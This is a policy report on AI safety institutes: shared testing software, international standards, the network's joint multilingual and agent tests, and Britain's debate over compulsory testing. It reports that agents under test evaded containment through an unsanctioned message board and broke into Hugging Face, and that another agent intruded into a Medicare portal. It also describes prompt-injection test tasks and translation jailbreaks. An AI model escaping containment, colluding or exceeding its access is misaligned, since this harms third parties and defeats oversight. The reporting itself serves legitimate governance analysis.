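Shared software can work as a standard in practice. AISI's Inspect divides an evaluation into a set of tasks, a procedure for giving the model those tasks and any tools it needs, and a rule for scoring the answers. Two institutes that run the same Inspect test with the same settings follow the same method down to the wording of each task, a level of precision that few written standards reach.

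Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, already use Inspect. They suggest that it could become the usual tool for public bodies, testing companies and AI laboratories if the British government keeps supporting it. New testing companies would then save the cost of building their own software, and Britain would gain lasting influence over how others test, along with a workforce that already knows the tool.

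AISI can release a new version of Inspect without a vote, so other countries have no formal say over the main version, though they can copy the code and change it. Using the same software also does not guarantee good tests. An institute can write an easy evaluation in Inspect, or run a hard one with too little computing power. A mistake in a shared test will affect everyone who uses it.

Inspect has no special status in trade law, because it did not come from an international standards body. An ISO document that sets out the principles, combined with Inspect tests that follow them, could overcome this. Singapore's proposal already mentions both kinds of work, but it does not make Inspect compulsory.

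A small institute may make better use of its staff by contributing a test than by seeking an editorship. If Kenya's researchers published a good Swahili version of a safeguard test in Inspect, then AISI or an American evaluator could run it on a new model the same day.

### Slow standards and fast models

Critics have good reason to complain that standards take too long. In April 2022, SC 42 decided to hold a vote on starting a project on checking whether AI systems meet their requirements. Two years later the target for publication was July 2025, and in October 2024 the committee moved it to July 2026. The committee's standard vocabulary of AI dates from 2022, and a draft amendment from ISO/IEC (2025) adds a definition of generative AI. The amendment's planned publication date was October 2026, almost four years after the launch of ChatGPT.

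AI models change much faster than standards. AISI estimated in February 2026 that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, they would double more than seven times during a 36-month standards project. According to Fort, committees typically revise a standard only every five years, although they can start earlier.

Defenders of standards reply that methods last longer than results. Advice to record how many times testers tried an attack will still be useful when today's models are obsolete, unlike a list of dangerous tasks. This is a fair answer for methods, but drafters who leave out every figure that might become outdated also leave out much of what would stop a company from running a weak test. Starting with a nearly finished draft, which institutes are well placed to write, would shorten the process without making the text vaguer.

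### Who supplies the experts

Fort describes standards bodies as mostly industry-led. National bodies collect the views of interested parties at home, and companies often have the most specialists and the strongest reasons to take part. This can lead to industry capture, where a process meant to serve the public comes to serve the companies it affects. SC 42's resolutions list editors by country, not employer, so readers cannot tell from them what share of the editors work for companies.

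Company experts also bring knowledge that nobody else has, and developers are more likely to follow a standard they helped to write. But they may write down what they already do, so that many companies adopt the standard but few change their practices. Such a standard could still improve practices at companies that lag behind the leaders.

Fort proposes that institutes become their countries' main advisers on AI standards. This would bring in experts who work for the public, but it would take a lot of staff time. If an institute with ten technical staff assigned one of them to a project for three years, it would use a tenth of its technical capacity on a single document. Smaller institutes could share the work by each following one project and briefing the others before votes.

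### Management standards and catastrophic risk

The most serious objection is that the standards mostly concern subjects other than catastrophic risk. Fort found in 2024 that standards bodies had concentrated on terminology and general AI, and were only beginning to address risk management. None of the 34 resolutions SC 42 passed that October mentions biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

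Some general projects are more relevant to these dangers. A specification on the controllability of AI systems has a Chinese editor, and a Japanese expert is editing guidance on human oversight that extends it. The standard on logging, which has a British editor, could help investigators reconstruct what an AI agent did. But these documents are for AI systems of every kind and are not written on the assumption that a model will try to evade its overseers.

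General standards can matter more when a law applies them to extreme risks. The safety frameworks that California and New York require are about catastrophic risk, so a developer that adopts a general red-teaming standard in its framework would have to use it when testing whether its models could help with weapons or cyberattacks. So far this is only a possibility, because the laws let developers decide which standards to include.

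Some tests for catastrophic risks have to use secret questions, but a standard can still state how to conduct them. An institute could propose a short clause for the Korean red-teaming specification, which is due in December 2027. The clause would require testers to report how many attempts they made, how much computing power they used and whether the developer had switched off its filters. These details would reveal nothing dangerous, and they would help governments judge whether a reassuring result came from a safe model or a weak test.

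## Setting the agenda through the network of institutes

Agenda-setting power is influence over which questions a group takes up. Voting power matters only once a question is before the group, so a country with an equal vote on a standards committee may spend years voting on other countries' proposals. Prestige also differs from agenda-setting power, because an institute can host meetings and share the credit for reports without changing what anyone tests.

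In theory, a member of the Network without a frontier developer, such as Kenya or Singapore, can propose a subject and help design a test for it. Larger institutes would then run the test on models the smaller member could not obtain, and developers would start checking for the same fault themselves. This reduces catastrophic risk only if the Network chooses smaller members' subjects and keeps them on the agenda, developers respond, and the faults could contribute to very large harm.

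### The joint tests of 2024 and 2025

Members published three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025.

| Published | Models | What the institutes tested | Lead institutes | Others that ran models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Mathematics, reading comprehension, and general knowledge in 14 languages | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Not recorded |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in the language tests | Safeguards in ten languages; hacking | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Australia |
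| July 2025 | Unnamed models, two in each part | Fraud and data leaks by AI agents in nine languages; hacking | Singapore, United Kingdom | Australia, France, South Korea, EU AI Office |

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the November 2024 exercise as a "proof-of-concept" for testing across borders. According to notes by Korea AISI, South Korea's institute, the exercise showed that testing in several languages was feasible and that the institutes needed to align their methods.

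For the February 2025 test, institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, copyright and ways of tricking a model. Singapore put them to two models, and speakers of each language judged the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model answered acceptably 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, though on privacy they were weaker in English. The models were most vulnerable to attempts to trick them, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of these attempts acceptably.

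In July 2025 the models acted as agents with simulated tools. Some tasks openly requested a crime, while others hid a malicious instruction in material the agent had to read. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for one model and 23% for the other. Some failures were harmless, because agents also failed if they refused an innocent task. Even so, such low rates suggest that safeguards work less well when a model acts than when it answers questions.

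Joint findings can become outdated quickly. In the hacking part of that exercise, doubling one model's budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the word fragments a model processes) hardly improved its success on the harder challenges. Only a year later, AISI warned that low-budget tests can understate a model's abilities.

### Where the testers disagreed

Much of the disagreement was about scoring. The institutes had both people and AI models grade the answers, to find out whether automatic grading was reliable. In February 2025 the AI grader disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15.0% of Telugu ones. In July 2025 the rate ranged from 15% to 41%, depending on the language and the grader, and was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The AI graders were usually too lenient, and often passed answers that began with a warning but then gave the harmful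 advice.

This matters for catastrophic risk even though none of the language tests concerned weapons. An institute that used the same kind of grader to check whether a model would explain a pathogen in Kiswahili could wrongly conclude that the safeguards worked.

Human graders in the July test also disagreed over whether an agent could safely send a doctor personal data that identified the patient. Canada's institute objected that one February prompt, about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, made no sense as a test of misuse in Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016. France rewrote the AI grader's instructions because the original version had it work out something the testers already knew.

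### Who chose the subjects

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each of the ten members did in the three exercises. It distinguishes setting the rules of a test, such as what counts as harm and how to score it, from contributing tasks or languages under someone else's rules. In every exercise, the institutes that led also ran the models and built the analysis tools.

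Singapore is the best evidence that a country without a frontier developer can set the agenda. It was a lead institute in all three exercises. The US institute ran the 14-language test in the pilot, but that test measured general knowledge. Under Singapore's leadership, the Network began to test whether safeguards still work in other languages. Members discussed the categories of harm together, but Singapore supplied the software and the graders' instructions, so it largely determined how members applied those categories.

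Kenya had a smaller but real influence. In February 2025 its staff graded and analysed answers in Kiswahili. By July they had written ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, about an eighth of all the fraud tasks. Only one other non-lead member contributed new tasks. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks and scored them under its own framework, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises. Canada is a rich country, so national wealth cannot fully explain the division of work. Kenya or Canada may have chosen its role.

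Smaller members have also led work outside the tests. Australia and Canada led a research agenda on the risks of AI-generated content, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

Unlike Kenya, Singapore could carry out the test it wanted. A small institute that lacks the resources to do this could ask for direct access to the models and control of one part of an exercise, including its scoring, as Adan and colleagues recommend for every participant. Kenya could start with the fraud tasks it already has.

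### From San Diego to Seoul

In December 2025 members met in San Diego, alongside a large AI research conference, and adopted the Network's present name. The UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that Britain would become Network Coordinator. The role gives Britain some power to set the agenda, since it took charge of turning the discussions into detailed guidance.

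The members published what they agreed on on 12 February 2026. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points. Evaluators should set clear objectives, make their work repeatable, match test conditions to the purpose, check quality, report each evaluation separately, write findings that non-specialists can follow, and make sure results are valid. They should also consider different languages and cultures.

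The network's members had not settled what to test first, what to keep secret, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a whole AI system as well as the model inside it. They had also not agreed whether an evaluation should start from a "risk model", an account of how the ability under test could lead to real harm. That is a large gap for an institute concerned with catastrophic risk, because a test score means little without such an account.

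The Network (NAAIMES) completed its first guidance document in time for a July 2026 meeting in Seoul. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build. It covers existing automated tests, and most of its advice is about avoiding misleading scores.

For example, evaluators often try many prompts to get the best performance from a model. Under the guidance, they should do this on one set of questions and report results only from another. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 50 questions, and the model's true success rate is 30% with every prompt. If the scores differ only by chance, the best of the 20 will average about 42%, which would exaggerate the model's ability by 12 percentage points.

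Evaluators should also compare AI graders with human ones on a sample of answers, keep full records, and look for signs that a model has cheated or recognised that it was being tested. They should document the number of trials and whether the developer's safeguards were on.

The guidance does not explain how to build a new test or interpret a result. It also excludes red teaming, AI agents, a model's tendency to behave in certain ways, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something. An institute would need most of these to judge whether a model could help an attacker or escape control. The guidance covers automated tests because new evaluators will probably run them first, and the other methods may be addressed later. It also leaves open whether cheaper tests that use less computing power are good enough, an urgent question for institutes like Kenya's.

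Members have divided some open questions among themselves. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems, Canada's about what evaluators should disclose, and France's about priorities when money is short. France's institute advises starting with the decision that a test will inform and running a cheap version first. After Seoul, the members planned to concentrate on agents.

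### What happened to each subject

Neither the consensus statement nor the guidance attributes specific points to members, but comparing the two documents with earlier work gives some idea of which members' subjects were kept.

| Subject | Members that led or contributed it | Consensus, February 2026 | Guidance, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | United States | Main subject | Main subject |
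| Safeguards in several languages | Singapore, Japan | One of eight agreed points | No specific advice |
| AI agents | Singapore, United Kingdom | Part of an open question | Excluded, but next in line |
| Fraud and impersonation | Kenya | Absent | Absent |
| AI-generated content | Australia, Canada | Absent | Absent |

The American influence is the best documented. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), published the day after the consensus, the agreement "reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts", such as the US institute's draft on automated benchmark tests. NIST had an interest in taking credit, but the July guidance supports its account, naming that draft as its most notable source and referring to it throughout. The guidance also draws on British advice about getting the best performance from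 a model and on a Singaporean testing kit.

Small members have therefore got subjects tested, but most of those subjects are still missing from the Network's guidance. The language tests produced an agreed principle, but 17 months after the February 2025 exercise the guidance still did not explain how to follow it. One remedy is for small members to write the instructions before the next drafting round. Kenya and Singapore know from experience where automatic grading fails in Kiswahili and Telugu, and could write a page of advice on this for the planned guidance on agents.

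### Whether developers responded

Vij and colleagues advised developers to add material written in other languages to their training and testing, and to look for answers that include a warning but still give harmful help. No developer is publicly known to have changed a model or a testing routine because of this advice.

The closest sign of uptake comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers. Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) cites the Singapore-led testing in its discussion of safeguards that weaken outside English. Singapore had tested for this weakness using ordinary crime, and the brief extends the subject to catastrophic risks such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The citation is good evidence that the companies' own experts noticed the work. The evidence would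 be much stronger if a developer began testing its weapons safeguards in more languages and gave the joint tests as a reason.

Developers could also have started testing in multiple languages without the Network. Academic researchers had shown in 2023 that translating a request could bypass GPT-4's safeguards. Meta has commercial reasons to care how well agents work in other languages, because its users speak many of them. Its researchers Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *OmnilingualGAIA2*, tested seven agents in ten languages and found that they all did worse than in English, by 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points. They want reports on agents sold worldwide to include such tests as standard. Their study measures competence, whereas Singapore's measured safety, but a developer that followed their advice would have most of what it needs to test both.

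The Network made a response less likely by withholding which model did badly. The February 2025 report names the two models but does not identify which one scored 73.7%, and the July report names neither agent. Anonymity probably made cooperation easier and kept attention on methods, which was the stated purpose, but it also prevented customers and journalists from asking a particular company to explain its result.

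### Dropping "safety" from the name

Joining a network can also reduce a small country's influence if the strongest member persuades the others to work on its priorities. The network's new name, which omits "safety", looks like an example. The US institute dropped the word from its own name in June 2025 and hosted the San Diego meeting six months later. According to NIST, American participation in the Network is meant to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

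But Britain had removed "safety" from its own institute's name before the United States did, and it is not publicly known who proposed the change for the Network. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* interpreted the Network's new name as a move towards the science of measurement and away from a narrower focus on safety frameworks. The joint tests had always been mainly about methods. Members also completed the July 2025 exercise without the United States, so American support was not essential to their work.

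The Network's work is better evidence of its agenda than its name is. It published three joint tests in under nine months but, according to Adan and colleagues, had published no more by October 2026. The renaming did not cause this pause, which began five months earlier. Meanwhile, Britain and the United States tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 by themselves. The Network's agenda has narrowed from particular harms to general methods and moved closer to American work. This could be because Washington pressed for it, or because the US institute had a usable draft ready when others did not.

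What smaller members should do depends on which explanation is right. If the United States is blocking subjects, they would do better to organise tests among themselves, as nine members did in July 2025. If it is only supplying more text, they can compete by supplying their own. The published record fits the second explanation slightly better, because the consensus kept the point about languages and the members chose agents as their next subject.

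### India outside the Network

The Hindustan Times opinion piece of 1 October 2026 warned that if India waits, others will define AI safety for the developing world and "India will inherit their answers". Two weeks earlier, the newspaper's *The door is open* (2026) had urged the government to shape AI safety in a way that would set an example for emerging economies.

The joint tests give this argument some support. The Network tested models in Telugu and Hindi although it had no Indian member, and automatic grading was least reliable in those two languages and Kiswahili. An Indian institute could have supplied more graders, as well as tasks based on frauds that Indians encounter. It might also have questioned the scoring earlier.

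Membership would not have guaranteed any of this. Kenya was a member, and its language still had the same problem. India also has other ways to influence definitions, including its editors on the international standards committee. The Network's guidance binds nobody, so it would apply in India only if Indian regulators or companies chose to copy it. The most convincing version of the warning is that they might well do so if there were no Indian alternative.

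India could contribute to the Network's work without waiting for an invitation. Singapore put the datasets from the February 2025 test online, so an Indian laboratory could have several Telugu speakers grade the answers again and publish a better method, which the Network would have good reason to use. Indian officials also already have contacts among the Network's members, because India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, where the members had planned to meet.

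### Britain's G20 presidency

*How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, proposes using a larger forum, the G20 group of major economies. Britain could use its G20 presidency to lead efforts on global guardrails against losing control of AI. Chatham House says this would require the support of both the United States and China.

The country holding the G20 presidency hosts the meetings and proposes priorities, so Britain would set the agenda for a year for a group that includes India and China, neither of which belongs to the Network. But the G20 works by consensus, and any large member can block an agreement. Singapore is not a G20 member, and Kenya takes part only through the African Union. Moving the discussion there would strengthen India's position and weaken that of Singapore, the small country that has done most to shape the Network's tests.

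The institutes could give leaders an agreed way to measure the danger. They do not have one yet, because the Network's guidance does not cover agents or how models tend to behave, the two subjects most relevant to loss of control. Britain, which coordinates the Network, could press members to finish the guidance on agents before the G20 leaders meet. It could also invite Indian and Chinese researchers to try the methods first, since their governments are more likely to accept measurements that their own experts have checked.

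## Building expertise for a future regulator

To regulate frontier AI, a government needs people who can test a model, judge a developer's evidence that its model is safe, and work out what went wrong after an accident. An institute without legal powers can hire and train these people years in advance, which might let the government regulate more quickly and write better rules.

### Option value

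Option value is the value of being able to act later if the need arises. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed a version of the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered a planner who can develop a piece of land now or later, cannot undo the development, and does not yet know what the land is worth in its natural state. Even a planner who is indifferent to risk should sometimes wait, because new information may arrive.

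Suppose that building a dam now brings a benefit of 20, and that the valley, if left alone, will prove to be worth either 30 or nothing, with equal chances. The valley's average value is 15, so building is better if the planner has to decide now. But suppose the planner can wait a year and learn the valley's value first, though the delay reduces the dam's benefit to 18. The planner will then keep the valley if it is worth 30 and otherwise build the dam. Waiting therefore brings an average benefit of 24, which is 4 more than building now.

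The same reasoning supports paying people to study AI while a government decides whether to regulate it. It gives much less support to postponing regulation. In the valley example, waiting delays the irreversible step, but AI developers continue to release models while a government waits, and nobody can recall an open-weight one. Arrow and Fisher's planner also acts on the new information, which a government may fail to do.

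### What a head start is worth

A simple formula compares a country that has an institute with one that does not. With the institute, the expected benefit is p·(B + d·h) − c·T, and without it p0·B. The difference is the institute's value as preparation for a law:

**V = p·d·h − c·T − (p0 − p)·B**

- p is the chance of a law with the institute, and p0 the chance without it.
- d is the number of years of delay that the institute saves.
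- h is the benefit of each year saved.
- c is the institute's yearly cost.
- T is the number of years of waiting.
- B is the law's benefit without a head start.

This example uses invented numbers, with p = 0.4, d = 2, h = 10, c = 0.5 and T = 4. The head start is worth 0.4 × 2 × 10 = 8 on average, and the institute costs 0.5 × 4 = 2. The first two terms therefore give 8 − 2 = 6, which is also the value of V if the institute does not affect the chance of a law.

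Now let B be 50. If the institute lowers the chance of a law from 52% to 40%, the last term is 0.12 × 50 = 6, which cancels the whole gain. A fairly small fall is enough because having the law at all is worth much more than having it two years early. Whether institutes lower the chance of a law is disputed, and if one raised it, the last term would add to V.

The first two terms are less sensitive. With the other numbers unchanged, they stay positive until the chance of a law falls below 10% or the wait exceeds 16 years. Waits can be longer than that. The US Bureau of Mines, founded in 1910, had no right to enter a mine until 1941. The formula counts only time saved. If the institute's experience also made the law better, one would add that benefit to d·h.

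Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, put the British institute AISI's funding at £80 million a year. Four years would cost £320 million. With p = 0.4 and d = 2, the head start would cover that cost if each year of regulation were worth at least £400 million. A law would be worth that much if it cut the yearly chance of a £400 billion catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. This test is too strict, because the same staff also test models and report faults today.

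### Hiring and keeping testers

A head start lasts only if the experts stay or train others before they leave. After four years, about 32% of an institute's original team would remain if a quarter of the staff left each year, and about 66% if a tenth did. Newcomers can learn from colleagues and shared tests, so the institute would lose knowledge more slowly than it lost staff, but it would still have to relearn whatever nobody had written down.

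AISI has recruited well for a government body. It pays less than private companies, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing leading technical people into government. Early access to unreleased models probably helps attract them, so a long loss of access like the one in September 2026 could damage recruitment as well as testing. AISI's size doesn't indicate how long people stay, because the institute could replace half its staff every year without shrinking. Parliament could check retention if AISI published its yearly turnover and where leavers go.

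Competition for people who can test frontier models soundly is strong, and private companies employ more and more of them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, whose contributors include former AI chiefs of NIST and the National Security Agency, calls these people the scarcest resource for any oversight body.

Companies also hire people who know how government works. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, objected to one such hire in the committee's letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a state agency that funds ambitious research. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest. Testers may face a milder conflict if they hope to work one day for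 the companies they examine.

People move in the other direction too. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) records that former OpenAI and Anthropic employees gave evidence in October about leaving over safety concerns. An institute that hired such people would gain current knowledge of how developers work, which its long-serving staff gradually lose.

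### From testing to enforcement

A regulator does much more than test. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report to the House of Commons, identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. For each gap, the table lists what experienced testers could offer and what else a regulator would need.

| Gap | What testers could offer | What else a regulator would need |
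|---|---|---|
| Definitions of harm and acceptable risk | Evidence about which abilities are dangerous | A political decision on how much risk to accept |
| Power to obtain models | Knowledge of what to ask for | A law that reaches foreign companies |
| Independent checks of safety claims | Repeats of a developer's tests | An agreed standard of proof |
| Controls on training, internal use and containment | Experience with isolating agents | Inspectors inside companies |
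| Safety evidence before release | Judgement of whether the evidence is adequate | Deadlines, and penalties for missing them |
| Compulsory incident reports | Diagnosis of what went wrong | A legal definition of an incident |
| Power to stop a release | Warnings about a specific model | Procedures and appeals |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | Tests of open-weight models | Authority to act before the weights are public |
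| Liability and redress | Expert evidence in court | Rules on who pays |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Help in judging technical complaints | Employment law |

Testers could help in every row, but they could not close any of the gaps alone. Defining an incident, for example, needs both kinds of skill. Carla Baker, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, argued that the success of compulsory reporting depends on which organisations it covers and what counts as "frontier" or an "incident" (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). Baker added that reporting is of little use unless companies monitor their agents, citing an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal that took months to come to light.

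Enforcement also requires stronger evidence than a warning does. AISI's ten attempts with Mythos Preview on an undefended network gave a useful warning, but a company appealing against a ban would challenge both the small number of attempts and the lack of defenders. An institute that expects its work to support enforcement should practise running some tests to the standard a court would want, with more attempts, a fixed plan and complete records. The higher cost of such tests is a reason to run only a few.

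### The break-in at Hugging Face

An option to regulate does little good unless something prompts a government to use it. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. They had got round the limits of the test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

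In Britain the incident quickly became an argument for new law. On 4 September Onwurah wrote to the minister to ask what the incident meant for Britain's safety framework, whether the rules on reporting were adequate, and whether voluntary commitments from developers were still enough. On 12 October Narayan told parliament that the government was considering how to strengthen a cybersecurity bill to address loss of control, including by having near misses identified and reported (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). A week later the government tabled a new clause.

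The break-in was therefore a trigger, but probably not the only one. AISI had disclosed its own agents' attacks on real people in August, and the Medicare intrusion had also become public. Narayan's statement refers to increasingly autonomous agents in general, not to Hugging Face in particular.

The amount of time AISI's expertise saved is also uncertain. Narayan announced that the institute would work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the digital ministry on plans for responding when agents cause serious harm. Without AISI, the government would have had to find specialists during a crisis or rely on the companies involved, so AISI plausibly saved several months. A record of who drafted the clause and which AISI findings they used would be better evidence.

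The incident also showed a weakness in the usual idea of compulsory testing. A law requiring only outside testing before release would not have prevented the attack, because it happened during a developer's own evaluation. "Guardrails for growth" covers this danger separately, under controls on training, internal use and containment.

### Britain's lapsed plans for compulsory testing

British governments have been discussing a law for almost as long as AISI has existed. Early in 2024 the Conservative government set out its conditions for legislating. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, it would have to find that existing protections were no longer adequate, that targeted measures were available, that it could not be confident all relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures, and that existing legal powers were insufficient.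 Words such as "adequate" and "confident" left ministers free to decide that it was too early to legislate.

A Commons committee wanted more urgency, and Computer Weekly reported that its chair, Greg Clark, said the next government should "stand ready to legislate quickly" if regulators lacked the powers they needed. Labour won the election in July 2024 and said in the King's Speech that it would seek to place legal requirements on developers of the most powerful models.

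The promised AI bill did not follow. By April 2026 Narayan was telling parliament that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use, and that AISI's role was to build evidence for government decisions. Narayan (2026) wrote in a letter of 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The phrase describes an option the government keeps but does not use. In the formula, T grows while p stays uncertain.

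Ministers could reduce this uncertainty by stating a specific trigger in advance. For example, they could promise to introduce a bill if a developer released a model without giving AISI access, or if AISI found that a model could complete a particular dangerous task. They could still break the promise, but they would have to explain why.

### The October 2026 clause

The clause of 19 October would amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens security rules for essential services such as energy, water and health. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the clause as a measure to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring, with detailed rules and a consultation to follow. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes it as granting broad discretion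 to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, make developers test their models, and punish those that refuse.

Both descriptions can be right, because a clause with a modest purpose can still give ministers wide powers. Smith explains that the clause could reach a foreign developer if an energy company or data centre relied on the developer's model, because the developer could then count as a critical supplier. If no essential service used a company's model, the company might fall outside the clause, however dangerous the model was.

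Smith objected that the government had introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, which probably left one day for debate. This criticism is fair. When parliament has little time to examine a power, the quality of the detailed rules depends heavily on the expertise of the officials who write them afterwards. Ministers can make those rules much faster than parliament can pass a new Act, so the clause would give them a faster way to regulate, which AISI's testers could help them use.

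The bill had still not become law on 30 November, when the Prime Minister's Office promised in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) to pass it. The bill also requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

### "Guardrails for growth"

The Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade published its report on 18 November. The committee praises AISI but states that the institute "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. AISI lacks the legal power to require any of the three.

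The committee does not expect one law to be enough. It suggests combining specific rules for known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It reportedly wants a new regulator to be separate from AISI. That would fit its wish to protect developers' voluntary cooperation with AISI and the institute's access to talent, which the report says have made AISI's work possible.

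A second parliamentary committee had reached a similar view while dealing mainly with harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for an oversight body with real powers over the whole AI supply chain, according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026). A regulator with that remit would spend much of its time on everyday harms, so parliament would have to protect the part of the regulator's budget meant for catastrophic risk.

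Legislators have sometimes found it hard to get AISI's help. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director that AISI had not confirmed a meeting the committee had requested almost two months earlier. AISI gave evidence in October, but an institute inside government advises ministers first. If ministers hesitate to legislate, its expertise may not reach the people who want to.

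### The letter to the prime minister

At the end of November, AISI's two directors briefed Prime Minister Andy Burnham on the growing risks from AI in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They warned that AI abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, though they were highly uncertain about this. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

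Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and called for human control, transparency, independent verification and the use of AI for good. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. His office said that the Budget had provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

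The transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, is unusually direct evidence of influence. Burnham said the intervention had come from AISI and from talks with developers and other leaders, and he credited his predecessor Rishi Sunak with founding the institute. Burnham had already promised in September to put AI at the top of Britain's G20 agenda, so the letter did not create that plan, but it probably helped him state the danger more bluntly and with more authority.

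Six days later, on 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected legislation that would have turned the principle of independent verification into domestic law by requiring independent testing. The day before, Metreweli had called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before release, comparing this with safety checks on aircraft and medicines. Reynolds argued that because American and Chinese companies build the leading models, a British law could do little to restrain them and might leave Britain without the technology it needs to defend itself.

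Smith cites research that gives a rough idea of how much regulation affects releases. The Centre for the Governance of AI found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States. Britain had no law on frontier AI, so its 7% must have other causes, and the EU's stricter rules explain at most part of the four-point difference. The average effect of regulation therefore looks modest, but Reynolds could reply that one long delay to the best cyber model would matter more than many short ones.

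Reynolds's objection has little to do with a shortage of expertise, so making AISI larger would probably not change his mind. The institute could still weaken the objection by showing that it can test models quickly. If the essential checks took only a few days, a compulsory test would delay British users' access very little. But fast testing could not remove the risk that a company, or the US government, would refuse to hand the model over.

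The rejection does not necessarily conflict with the October clause, which concerns suppliers to essential services rather than every frontier model. Business Quarter also reports that the government wants to remain able to introduce protections before international talks conclude. AISI's expertise is now most likely to be used in those talks. Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and AISI is to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. For an international agreement, d would be the years of negotiation saved by already having a tested verification method.

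### South Korea and the United States

South Korea's parliament approved the AI Basic Act in December 2024, a month after the country's AI safety institute opened, so the institute contributed hardly anything to the law itself. It could still contribute to the detailed rules that the science ministry had to write before the Act took effect in January 2026, including which models are large enough to carry safety duties.

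The Korean case suggests that a state can pass a law first and build expertise before it takes effect. This avoids paying for years of preparation that may never lead to a law, but it gives officials only about a year to learn. The Act's fines also cannot exceed 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is trivial for a frontier developer, so the ministry's influence over foreign companies depends mainly on their wish to keep doing business in Korea.

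The most developed proposal in the United States came from Demis Hassabis of the AI developer Google DeepMind. On 14 July 2026 he proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokerage firms fund and a federal agency supervises. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work. On 17 July Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan.

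This design would build the move from voluntary to compulsory testing into the body from the start, so each step would not require a new crisis. Someone would still have to decide that the process had "proved itself", and companies that disliked the results would have a reason to argue that it had not. Industry funding is another weakness. The Council on Foreign Relations compares it to the funding of credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when their income came from the companies they rated. The Council's experts propose that neutral funders pay for defining "safe" and "tested", and that industry pay only for shared testing equipment.

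| Place | Who tests | Who enforces | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Safety institute | Science ministry | Law in force since January |
| European Union | AI Office | AI Office, for the Commission | Enforcement powers since August |
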